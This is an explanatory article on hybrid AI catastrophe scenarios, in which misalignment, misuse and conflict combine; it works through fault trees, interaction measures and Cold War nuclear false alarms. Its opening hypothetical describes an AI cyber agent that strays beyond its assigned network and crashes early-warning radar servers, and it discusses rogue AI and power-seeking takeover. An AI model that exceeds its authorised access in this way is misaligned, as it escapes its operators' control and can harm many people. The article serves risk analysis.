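# Hybrid AI Catastrophe Scenarios: How Misalignment, Misuse and Conflict Combine

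## What is a hybrid AI catastrophe scenario?

A hybrid AI catastrophe scenario is a path to catastrophe that requires two or more failures, none of which would be sufficient alone. Catastrophe here means an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control over the future. Anything smaller is a disaster or a shock. Hybrid scenarios start from lesser causes of different kinds, which people might have contained if each had occurred alone. Much of the writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) instead starts from one overwhelming cause, such as an AI that escapes all control or a terrorist who uses AI to build a weapon.

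In one hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed states are in a standoff at sea. One has a cyber agent, an AI system that breaks into computer networks and works there for hours without human direction. In tests, the agent sometimes entered networks outside its assignment when a task stalled. The defense ministry would normally wait for engineers to fix this before deploying the agent, but war looks days away, so it sends the agent to spy on the rival's naval supply network. The task stalls, and the agent enters a neighboring network and crashes a server that carries data from the rival's early-warning radars. The rival has no independent backup sensors, so when the radar data disappears, its commanders conclude that a first strike has begun and launch their nuclear weapons. The exchange that follows kills a large share of humanity.

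In this scenario, the three failures lead to nuclear war only in combination. If the agent had stayed inside its assigned network, it would never have touched the radars, and the standoff, though dangerous, would not have ended this way. Without the standoff, the ministry would have left the agent in the laboratory. Even if the agent had escaped, officers in peacetime would probably have treated the dark screens as a breakdown and picked up the telephone. With a second set of sensors, the commanders would have seen that no missiles were coming. The two states could still reach nuclear war in some other way without all three failures.

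The agent's habit is a case of misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. The misalignment is only partial because the habit does little harm in ordinary use and becomes dangerous under pressure, with more access or in unfamiliar conditions. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do serious harm. It calls for different protection because, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a system that follows instructions perfectly is no safeguard when the instruction itself is harmful. The invented case contains no misuse, but it would if a saboteur had deliberately aimed the agent at the radars. Conflict covers war, crisis and hostile rivalry between states, including arms races.

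A route is a causal path that ends in catastrophe. Each route is named after its main cause, as in the misalignment route, the misuse route or the conflict route. The invented case doesn't fit well under any of these names. An analyst of misalignment could classify it as a minor software fault that happened to coincide with other serious problems, and an analyst of nuclear war could classify it as another false alarm.

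### How one failure bears on another

The simplest link is a trigger: one failure sets off another that would not otherwise have happened then. The crashed server triggers the launch.

One failure can also make another more harmful without making it more likely. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of a military arms race that fills arsenals with AI-powered weapons. If people then lose control of those systems, far more people die than if the same systems had been running warehouses.

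A failure can also remove a safeguard that would have stopped another failure. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) compares this to Covid, which took up so much of the United Kingdom's governmental, medical and scientific effort that the health system had little spare capacity at the pandemic's peaks. A wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks could similarly tie up the responders a country would need if another emergency began during the attacks, even if the attacks didn't cause it.

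These links can overlap. Security analysts commonly treat risk as the product of a threat (someone able and willing to do harm), a vulnerability (a weakness that lets the threat through) and a consequence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses this formula and then describes where it fits AI poorly. Poor training, weak oversight or loose access control is normally a vulnerability that an outsider could exploit. In a sufficiently capable and autonomous AI system, the same weakness could create the threat by letting the system develop and act on objectives that conflict with what people intended. The think tank compares such a system to an insider who already holds valid credentials.

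Failures can also coincide without one causing another. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish propagation, in which one failure causes the next, from common causes, in which shared models, infrastructure or operating conditions make several things fail at once. The standoff in the invented case is a common cause. It rushes the ministry and makes the rival's commanders nervous, but neither effect causes the other. The distinction matters for prevention because cutting the connection between two networks does not fix a flaw they share.

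An interaction is any effect that one danger has on the probability or severity of harm from another, including a helpful effect. Bales notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms. He sets such cases aside because his subject is how things could go badly wrong. That is a fair choice for describing a danger, but it means his argument cannot show whether interactions increase or reduce harm overall.

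### From lists of causes to links between them

The idea that small failures can combine into a large one predates the debate about AI. Its best-known source is the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", from a 1984 book on high-risk technologies. According to the summary in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), complex and tightly coupled systems are prone to accidents in which minor failures interact in unforeseen ways, even when each component appears to work as intended. In a tightly coupled system, a problem in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene.

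Catalogues of AI risk have mostly gone the other way and listed causes one by one. Hendrycks and colleagues name four:

- malicious use, in which people set out to cause harm with AI;
- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them;
- organizational risks, meaning accidents that arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that build them;
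- rogue AIs, systems that people cannot control.

Each cause gets its own chapter, and about a page near the end covers how the four can "combine, trigger, and reinforce one another". In one chain, a race between companies leads a firm to save money on information security. One of its AI systems leaks, which makes it more likely that someone with malicious intent will get hold of it and use it. In another, an intense race and a weak safety culture lead a research team to mistake general gains in capability for gains in safety. Development speeds up, which leaves less time to learn how to control the systems and adds to the original competitive pressure, until someone releases a powerful system that escapes control.

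These chains are illustrations, with no estimate of how often any link would hold. The first is looser than a strict hybrid scenario because the race makes the misuse more likely but isn't necessary for it. A malicious person might obtain a capable model without a leak, for example from a developer that publishes its models openly. Much of the literature on connected risks describes looser interactions like this one. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction mathematically. Multiplying the factors implies that the risk is zero if any factor is zero, and that assumption needs a justification for each pathway. The threat, vulnerability and consequence formula multiplies its terms in this way, and the Federation of American Scientists treats it as a rule of thumb because adversaries adapt and the three terms change with one another.

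The most official work still usually lists risks separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control under malfunctions. None of the eight topics under those headings is a combination, and war between states has no heading of its own. Separate categories do make risks easier to rate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that asked 272 experts to assess risks over a five-year horizon, used 24 categories meant to cover everything without overlapping, because the experts had to rate clearly distinct risks. But such a list has no entry for a combination, so an expert who is worried about one must count it under one of its parts or leave it out.

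Other recent taxonomies cover these links more fully. Chin maps six catastrophic risks, including cyberattack, sudden loss of control and geopolitical conflict, and draws a separate pathway from hazard to harm for each. Chin acknowledges only in the summary that real risks are far more interconnected, giving the example of an AI race that ends with an authoritarian regime launching an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, build the links into the classification itself. They keep three causes (misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, the last meaning harm that emerges from AI's place in society and that no single actor intended) and add "risk amplifiers" that worsen all three, such as competition, accidents and corporate indifference. They argue that racing lets dangerous capabilities reach bad actors before security is ready,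 cuts the time for safety testing, and embeds AI in critical infrastructure before society can adapt. They expect most real AI risks to be combinations, and cite a review of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which did not fit cleanly into any one category. This is good evidence that the categories overlap, but weaker evidence that combinations are what could cause a catastrophe, since most documented risks are nowhere near that scale.

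Sienicki and Sienicki formalize the problem by giving autonomous misalignment, misuse, organizational failure and competition a score each, with its own list of contributing factors, and combining the four scores through a function, Φ. The function cannot be a simple sum of independent parts, because competition may weaken safeguards, organizational failures may widen access, and misuse may involve autonomous systems. They leave the form of Φ unspecified.

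Two of the recent works focus mainly on the interactions. The Federation of American Scientists, after workshops that more than 300 people attended, concluded that AI risk "does not sit within any single domain or threat actor" and arises from interactions between capable tools and the institutions around them. This is the judgment of many specialists, and nobody has measured it. Bales offers the most explicit argument. He defines a polycrisis as a case in which AI causes several distinct harms, the harms interact so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and the result causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The main mechanism he describes is that one harm weakens safeguards against others. Inequality, disinformation and exhaustion of resources could each leave a society less able to deal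 with other problems. He claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study. His definition is broader than that of a hybrid scenario because it does not require the interactions to have been necessary for the catastrophe.

### The objection from added steps

Elementary probability gives a strong reason to doubt hybrid scenarios. A story that requires several things to happen can never be more probable than the least probable of them. If a story needs three independent failures, each with a chance of one in ten, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. Adding detail tends to make a story feel more believable, even though it makes the story less probable. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly conclude that each step needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not carry over to the whole path. For example, evidence that AI agents overreach does not show that a nuclear power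 would mistake the overreach for an attack.

The objection is sound, but it compares a story only with its own steps, so it does not show that hybrid stories are less probable than stories with a single main cause, which also have many steps. An AI system that seizes power alone must be capable of doing so, be disposed to try, get past its safeguards and defeat the human response. Sienicki and Sienicki's illustrative sequence has six transitions between a hazardous use of AI and a permanent loss, whatever the initial cause.

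The steps are also not independent, at least in the cases that worry people. If the first of the three failures raises the chance of each of the others to one in two, the probability of all three rises from one in a thousand to one in forty. That is still lower, as it must be, than the one-in-ten chance of the first failure alone. Bales relies on this kind of dependence to answer skeptics of AI takeover, who doubt that an AI system would be powerful enough to overcome human society, or eager enough for power to risk trying. He replies that an attempt would need less capability and carry less risk in a society already weakened by other harms. "Takeover during a polycrisis" is still less probable than "takeover", since the first is a special case of the second. But a takeover may well be more probable if a polycrisis is under way than if none is, and that comparison is the one that matters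 when deciding whether to prevent the polycrisis.

The total risk from hybrid scenarios is the chance that at least one of them happens, and many improbable scenarios can add up to a probable outcome. For example, a hundred mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a one in a thousand chance, have a combined chance of one in ten. The real total may not be large, because people can invent scenarios without limit, many scenarios describe the same event in different words, and a whole group of them may depend on one failure that never occurs. So the objection rules out confidence in any particular hybrid scenario, but it doesn't settle how large the total risk is. Estimating that requires evidence about how often the failures occur and how strongly they depend on each other.

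A strict hybrid scenario requires several failures, which makes it improbable and also means that fixing any one of them would prevent it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which argues against a race to artificial general intelligence, considers the opposite case, in which there are several independent dangers and any one could cause a catastrophe. In that case, solving alignment removes one danger but leaves the others. How much fixing one failure in a hybrid scenario lowers the overall risk depends on whether other paths to catastrophe remain open and whether they require the same failure.

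## When is combined risk larger than the sum of its parts?

It is tempting to extend Bales's claim about a polycrisis from damage to probability, and to conclude that the total risk of catastrophe is larger than the sum of the risks from each route. Taken literally, that is impossible. For any two events A and B, the probability that at least one of them happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

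If A is a catastrophe by the misalignment route and B is a catastrophe by the conflict route, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The last term removes the double counting of outcomes that belong to both routes. It can't be negative, so the total can't exceed the sum of the two probabilities, however much each danger increases the other. With three or more routes the formula is longer, but the sum is still the upper limit.

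The rule assumes that each estimate covers every way its route can occur. The total risk can exceed the sum of the published estimates only if those estimates are incomplete, either because nobody counted the joint paths or because each analyst assessed one danger as if the other were absent.

Suppose misalignment alone has a 4% chance of causing catastrophe, conflict alone has a 3% chance, and paths that need both have a 2% chance. If these outcomes are mutually exclusive, the total risk is 9%. But if a misalignment specialist and a war specialist each estimate the risk from their own field, the sum of their estimates depends on who counts the joint paths. If neither does, the sum is 7%. If only one does, it is 9%. If both do, they report 6% and 5%, and the sum of 11% is too high because the joint paths are counted twice.

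It is often unclear whether published estimates already include scenarios that combine risks. The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a blog post, lists five kinds of AI failure that the AI figure might cover, including misuse by a malicious operator and AI systems that destabilize nuclear strategy as a by-product, but finds it unclear which of them Ord included. A nuclear war that began with an AI accident might therefore be counted in either estimate, both or neither. Adding a joint path with a probability of 1 in 500 would barely change the AI figure but would triple the nuclear figure.

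Some assessments explicitly limit their scope. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers only misaligned power-seeking, in which capable systems with the wrong goals seek power and end up disempowering humanity, and it treats misuse as a separate pathway. This is a reasonable way to review evidence, but a takeover that succeeded because a human saboteur helped would fit both pathways. Anyone adding up separate assessments of the two would have to check whether either had counted it.

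Researchers on natural hazards have the same problem. According to *Basic principles of multi-risk assessment* (2012), analysts usually evaluate each hazard separately, which implicitly assumes that the hazards are independent. The total risk can then be higher than the sum of the separate results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that current methods for modeling AI risk cannot handle the number of variables or the interactions between them. Its agenda covers catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, but not war between states.

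### Joint paths in a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that shows joint paths to an outcome. Engineers start from the outcome they want to avoid, called the top event, and work backward through its immediate causes until they reach basic events that they don't break down further. The NASA manual *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes two basic ways of joining causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, while an AND gate means that all of them must occur. In one of the manual's examples, a power line goes dead only if two fuel cells and a battery all fail.

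A cut set is a set of basic events that produces the top event if all of them occur. It is minimal if removing any one event would prevent the top event. Failures of the two fuel cells and the battery form a minimal cut set. A hybrid scenario in the strict sense is a minimal cut set that contains different kinds of failure. In the invented naval standoff, the set is the agent's habit of straying, the standoff itself and the missing backup sensors. Catastrophe as a whole sits above an OR gate that joins many minimal cut sets, and a list of separate routes tends to pick out the sets with only one kind of failure.

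Analysts can also lose joint paths during the calculation, because they normally sort the cut sets by probability and discard the least likely. This does little harm unless there are many discarded sets and their probabilities add up. The NASA manual warns that dangerous scenarios can arise from several likely, nearly harmless events, and that these scenarios often threaten safety more than a single rare mishap does. The warning is based on experience with engineered systems, whose parts and connections are known. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment requires analysts to specify failures in advance, which is much harder for general-purpose AI.

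When failures depend on one another, as those in a hybrid scenario often do, the second input of an AND gate has to be "B, given that A has occurred". Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree in which six conditions must all hold:

- superintelligence is possible through an AI system that improves itself;
- someone builds the initial system;
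- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the system safe goals fail;
- the system doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on them.

The tree includes no probabilities. None of its six conditions is a war or an arms race, but either could make several of them more likely at once, for example by weakening containment and cutting short the work on safe goals. Multiplying six separate estimates would therefore give too low a figure. Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each event depends on others, can represent such links, but Jackson and colleagues note that it is difficult to get reliable numbers for them from experts.

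### The interaction contrast

When analysts have assessed each danger with the other absent, the natural question is how much more risk there is when both are present than the separate assessments would predict. Epidemiologists ask the same question about causes of disease. Write p₀₀ for the risk with neither factor, p₁₀ and p₀₁ for the risk with only the first or only the second, and p₁₁ for the risk with both. The interaction contrast is

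p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀.

The last term adds back the baseline p₀₀ because p₁₀ and p₀₁ each include it, so subtracting both removes it twice. The effects are superadditive if the contrast is positive and subadditive if it is negative.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates the measure with data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.50% with both. If the two effects had simply added up, the risk with both would have been 1.51%. The contrast is the difference, 2.99 percentage points.

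Many studies report only risk ratios, which show how many times higher the risk is in one group than in another. Dividing the contrast by the baseline risk, p₀₀, lets us write it in terms of these ratios as RR₁₁ − RR₁₀ − RR₀₁ + 1, where each RR is a risk divided by p₀₀. This is the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI), which VanderWeele and Knol trace to the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's 1986 work. For smoking and asbestos, it is about 27. RERI always has the same sign as the contrast, but its size depends on the baseline risk. *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis* explains that multiplying RERI by the baseline risk gives the absolute risk due to the interaction. If the baseline risk of an AI catastrophe were one in a million, a RERI of 27 would mean that the interaction added a risk of 27 in a million.

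An invented example shows how the contrast affects total risk. Over some period, the risk of catastrophe is 1% with neither factor, 3% with misalignment only, 4% with conflict only and 15% with both. The contrast is 15 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 9 percentage points, and the RERI is also 9 because the baseline is 1%. Misalignment has a probability of 0.3 and conflict has a probability of 0.2, and the two are independent.

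| Situation | Probability of the situation | Risk of catastrophe in it | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.56 | 1% | 0.56% |
| Misalignment only | 0.24 | 3% | 0.72% |
| Conflict only | 0.14 | 4% | 0.56% |
| Both | 0.06 | 15% | 0.90% |
| All situations | 1.00 | | 2.74% |

If the effects were additive, the risk with both factors present would be 6% instead of 15%, and the total risk would be 2.20%. Two analysts who each studied one factor and assumed the other was absent would get the same total by combining their results. Starting from the 1% baseline, one would find that misalignment adds 2 points with a probability of 0.3, and the other that conflict adds 3 points with a probability of 0.2. Their total would be 0.54 points too low, which is the 9-point difference between 15% and 6% multiplied by the 6% chance that both factors are present.

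The interaction more than doubles the risk when the two dangers coincide, but it raises the total risk by only about a quarter because they rarely coincide. If their probabilities were 0.03 and 0.02, the same contrast would add about 0.005 percentage points. If they were 0.9 and 0.8, the total would be 11.68%, compared with 5.20% if the effects were only additive. A large contrast therefore doesn't indicate a large total risk unless both dangers are common.

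Analysts make the opposite error when they study each danger in a world where the other is sometimes present and then add their results. Measured this way, misalignment raises the risk by an average of 3.8 percentage points, from 1.6% to 5.4%, and conflict raises it by an average of 5.7 points. Weighting these effects by 0.3 and 0.2 and adding the baseline gives 3.28%, which is 0.54 points too high because the sum counts the interaction twice.

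The contrast also shows where a remedy would do the most good. In the example, repairing a misaligned system lowers the risk by 2 percentage points in peacetime, from 3% to 1%, and by 11 points during a conflict, from 15% to 4%. VanderWeele and Knol similarly conclude from the lung cancer data that removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives.

Under certain conditions, a large contrast also implies that strict hybrid scenarios exist. VanderWeele and Knol show that if p₁₁ exceeds p₁₀ + p₀₁, and nothing else distorts the comparison, there must be some people who would get the disease with both exposures but not with only one. For a catastrophe, we consider possible histories instead of people. In the example, 15 − 3 − 4 = 8, so in at least 8 of every 100 possible histories the two dangers together cause a catastrophe that neither would have caused alone.

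Analysing scenarios with three failures, like the naval standoff, takes more data. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* extends the RERI to any number of factors, but each added factor doubles the number of combinations to assess. Three factors require measuring eight separate risks. For an AI catastrophe, nobody has measured even the four risks needed for two factors.

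### Adding or multiplying

Whether two dangers amplify each other depends on how their effects are assumed to combine without any interaction. The interaction contrast assumes that the effects would add, but researchers also often assume that they would multiply. In the example, misalignment triples the baseline risk and conflict quadruples it, so the predicted risk with both is 6% if the effects add and 12% if they multiply. The actual figure in the example, 15%, is higher than both predictions. If it were 10%, it would be higher than only the additive one. One analyst could then truthfully report that the dangers reinforce each other, and another that each matters proportionally less when the other is present.

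The lung cancer data show the same pattern. Smoking and asbestos together raised the risk about 41-fold, less than the roughly 53-fold increase predicted by multiplying their separate effects. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both factors have any effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Saying that misalignment and conflict "interact" is therefore not very informative without specifying the scale.

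The additive scale is the right one for total risk, because the total is a sum over situations. It is also the usual choice for public health decisions. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) cites a 2007 guideline for reporting epidemiological studies that described this preference as a consensus. However, VanderWeele and Knol discuss a sample of 75 studies, of which 61% assessed some interaction but only one reported an additive measure. They suggest the likely reason is convenience, since standard software produces the multiplicative measure automatically. They recommend reporting both, partly because ratios may vary less from one setting to another.

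When two factors each raise a risk and their effects multiply, the combined effect is superadditive. If one factor triples a 1% baseline risk and another quadruples it, the risk with both is 12%, and the contrast is 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6 percentage points. This can happen even if neither danger changes how the other works. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that develops in two independent stages, each with a 1% chance. One exposure raises the chance of the first stage to 2%, and another raises the chance of the second to 5%. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both, so the contrast is 0.04 percentage points.

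The same arithmetic applies when an AI system strays into a foreign network and a government mistakes the intrusion for an attack. Even if misalignment affects only the first step and conflict affects only the second, their joint effect is superadditive because the path requires both steps (an AND gate). Some superadditivity follows whenever such a path exists and each danger makes a different step more likely, though in this case the amount is tiny.

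When dangers are independent and each could cause a catastrophe by itself, their combined risk is subadditive, meaning slightly less than the sum of the separate risks. If there are only two such dangers and each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 19%, not 20%, because simple addition double-counts the 1% chance that both would. Analysts call these competing risks, since only the first danger to strike can cause the final outcome.

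When the separate risks are high enough, the combined risk cannot exceed the sum of its parts, because no probability can exceed 100%. Suppose the risk is 5% with neither factor, 15% with conflict only and 90% with misalignment only. Adding the increase from each factor to the 5% baseline already gives 100%. If the risk with misalignment only were any higher, the combined risk would have to be smaller than the sum. Someone who believes that advanced misaligned AI almost certainly leads to catastrophe therefore has little reason to worry that conflict will make such a system more dangerous. Conflict could still matter a great deal by making it more likely that someone builds the system.

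### Interaction and correlation

Two dangers are correlated if the presence of one makes the presence of the other more or less likely. The interaction contrast measures something else, namely what happens to the risk when both are present. In the worked example, the total risk is

2.20% + (9 percentage points × the probability that both are present).

If the dangers are independent, the probability that both occur is 0.06 and the total is 2.74%. If every conflict coincides with misalignment, but each danger is as common as before, the probability of both rises to 0.20 and the total to 4.00%. If the two never coincide, the total falls to 2.20%. With a contrast of zero, the total would be 2.20% in all three cases. Correlation without interaction therefore changes when catastrophes happen but not their overall probability. Interaction has no effect on the total if the dangers never coincide.

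When two dangers are correlated because one causes the other, the second also becomes more common. If conflict raised the probability of misalignment from 0.3 to 0.6, for instance because governments skipped testing, the total risk in the example would rise from 2.74% to 3.40%. Even if the effects were only additive, it would rise from 2.20% to 2.32%. Conflict can therefore worsen misalignment risk by making misaligned systems more common or by making each one more dangerous. The interaction contrast measures only the second effect, so it can be zero even when one danger makes the other more likely.

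Geoscientists similarly distinguish between hazards that influence one another and hazards that only coincide. In a classification on the European Geosciences Union's blog, an avalanche that destroys a protective forest influences later rockfalls by making them more frequent and larger, while the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines only coincided with a typhoon. Even unrelated hazards can interact in the harm they cause. Wet ash weighs more than dry ash, so a roof may collapse under ash and rain together.

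An apparent interaction may also come from a third factor. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a trial in which a housing program keeps homeless people out of hospital more effectively if they have jobs. Finding jobs for the others might not help, because employment could be a sign of better mental health, which could be what makes the program work. Similarly, if AI accidents did more harm in countries involved in conflicts, weak institutions might be contributing to both the conflicts and the greater harm. Making peace would then leave much of the extra danger in place. An analyst has to rule out such explanations before claiming that ending a conflict would make misalignment less dangerous.

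### Probability and severity

All of these calculations treat catastrophe as something that either happens or doesn't, so they leave out interactions that make an event worse without making it more likely. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 1,000 people, an epidemic would kill 10,000, and the two together would kill 50,000. Calculating the same contrast with deaths instead of probabilities gives 39,000 additional deaths, even if neither event affects the chance of the other.

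A threshold turns such differences in severity into differences in probability. Suppose an event counts as a catastrophe only if it kills at least 10% of humanity, and two disasters would each kill a separate 6%. Neither is a catastrophe alone, but together they kill 12% and are one, even though their death tolls simply add. In a fault tree with catastrophe as the top event, the two disasters would sit below an AND gate. Some superadditivity therefore results from the analyst's choice of threshold, and a lower or higher one could remove it.

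A single probability of existential catastrophe doesn't show how outcomes above the threshold differ in severity. *Total existential risk*, an entry in an online reference work for the effective altruism community, explains that comparing risks by their share of the total assumes that they differ in probability but not in severity. It says this assumption is usually justified for existential catastrophes, but makes an exception for outcomes that create suffering on a vast scale in addition to destroying humanity's potential. If a combination of dangers made such outcomes more likely relative to other catastrophes, the situation would be worse even if the total risk stayed the same.

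## What do Cold War false alarms show about faults that coincide with crises?

The best-documented case of a technical fault combining with a political crisis comes from nuclear early warning. The United States and the Soviet Union built radars, and later satellites, to detect missile launches, and both countries' systems repeatedly gave false alarms. Leaders who believed a false alarm could start an inadvertent nuclear war by launching what they thought was a counterattack but was really the first strike. The risk is highest under launch on warning, a policy of firing on sensor data alone, before any incoming warhead has exploded.

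### The main incidents

Two false alarms occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba led the United States and the Soviet Union to put their nuclear forces on alert. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes both, drawing mostly on a 1993 book by the political scientist Scott Sagan. On 25 October, a bear at a site in Minnesota was mistaken for an intruder, and a klaxon at an air base in Wisconsin sounded the order to launch instead of an intruder alarm. Nuclear-armed aircraft headed for the runway before anyone corrected the mistake.

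On the morning of 28 October, operators at a New Jersey radar station warned that a missile was minutes from striking Florida. When nothing exploded, they found that a satellite had come into view while they were running a test tape of a simulated attack. Another facility normally told them when to expect satellites, but the crisis had diverted it to other work, and the radars that could have checked the report weren't operating. The crisis helped cause the false alarm and also made it more dangerous.

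The crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 came closer to a different kind of misjudgment near Cuba. Around 27 October, US ships dropped practice depth charges to force the submarine to surface. It carried a nuclear torpedo, and its crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days and did not know whether war had begun. Some accounts credit the officer Vasili Arkhipov with blocking a launch, but the submarine's communications officer later denied that the crew was ever close to firing deliberately.

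The alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not coincide with any direct confrontation between the superpowers, though relations had worsened by mid-1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning center, showed a large Soviet attack. Missile crews went on high alert and bombers prepared to take off. In Baum and colleagues' account, a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake, and officers stood down after six minutes because radars and satellites showed nothing. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, gives a more alarming account, in which the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. The cause is also uncertain, since the Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes the alarm to routine testing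 on an overworked computer system.

In June 1980, a faulty computer chip repeatedly triggered alerts, and bomber crews again got ready to take off, stopping when other warning systems showed no attack. After three incidents in May and June, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter he considered the situation "very serious".

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came during a period of high tension but not an open standoff. Podvig (2025) reconstructs the incident in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. A computer processing satellite data reported one missile launched from the United States, then several more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, found nothing on the visual display and told his superiors that the alarm was false. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Petrov later gave three reasons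 for his judgment: a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense year, a real one would have involved far more missiles, and the system was new and unreliable.

Whether 1983 counts as a crisis depends on whose view one takes. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike, and that from 1981 one of the KGB's main objectives was to detect preparations for one. In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett calls a situation a "one-sided crisis" when only one country perceives it as a crisis. His example is Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet leaders suspected was cover for an attack. One-sided crises are especially hard to manage because the country that perceives no crisis sees no reason to take extra care.

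The last well-known alarm came in a calm period. On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from Norway. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to speak with military leaders.

### How a crisis can lower the standard of proof

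Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built a model of how an alarm could lead to a launch. They based it on the three levels of conference in the US warning system:

1. Officers hold a missile display conference when one sensor system reports a possible attack.
2. If a second system supports the report, more senior officers join a threat assessment conference.
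3. If NORAD has high confidence that the attack is real, the president joins a missile attack conference and decides whether to launch.

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy officer's master's thesis, gives NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983. There were between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year to evaluate possible threats, but only six threat assessment conferences, the next level up, in the whole period, two each in 1978, 1979 and 1980. No missile attack conference had ever taken place. Marsh adds that the sensor sites themselves had no sign of a launch in any of the six threat assessments, so officers sometimes reached that level without the support it was supposed to require.

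The outcome then depends on the decision time, which is how many minutes leaders have before an incoming attack could prevent a coordinated response. Barrett and colleagues estimate that, in a crisis, the most likely decision time for a missile fired from land is about 20 minutes for the United States and 16 for Russia. For a missile fired from a nearby submarine, it is about 3 minutes for the United States and practically zero for Russia.

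They assume that in calm periods both countries wait for two kinds of sensor, satellites and radars, to agree. In a crisis, one kind is enough. A first-level alarm can then go all the way to the country's leaders if operators fail to resolve it within the decision time. If alarms last y minutes on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, the chance that one is still unresolved after w minutes is

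P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y).

The most likely value of y in the model is 3.5 minutes. At that value, about 0.3% of alarms would remain unresolved after 20 minutes, but about 40% would after 3.25 minutes, the model's most likely figure for a submarine attack on the United States. A month-long crisis would include about 12 alarms at a rate of 149 a year, the middle figure in NORAD's data.

The assumption that crises lower the standard of proof has some support. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command quoted by Barrett and colleagues, wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two justified high confidence. Since intelligence would point toward war during a crisis, the crisis could supply one of the two signs. Blair also wrote that NORAD feared sabotage enough to treat an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign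 of attack. Under that rule, the dark radar screens in the hypothetical naval standoff would count as evidence of a first strike.

### The estimated risk in calm and in crisis

The model also includes the probability that leaders would launch once an alarm reached them. There are almost no data on this, so Barrett and colleagues treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on the available cases. If leaders have declined to launch in all of n cases, the average of the resulting distribution is 1/(n + 2). They count one case in calm periods, the Norwegian rocket, which gives an average of one in three, and no cases in crises, which gives one in two. These figures reflect ignorance about how leaders would behave rather than evidence of it.

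They put the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis between 0 and 6%, with 2% the most likely value, and assume that each crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. The two countries would therefore spend less than 0.2% of the time in crisis. The June 2013 preprint gives these annual probabilities of inadvertent nuclear war:

| Assumption about calm periods | Mean | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm or in crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
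| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

Crises thus account for about half the risk if we compare the means, and a third if we compare the medians. Either way, a day of crisis is hundreds of times more dangerous than a day of calm. Much of the difference comes from the rule that common first-level alarms count in a crisis. Under the assumption in the second row, almost every path to inadvertent war is a hybrid scenario in the strict sense, because it needs both a false alarm and a crisis.

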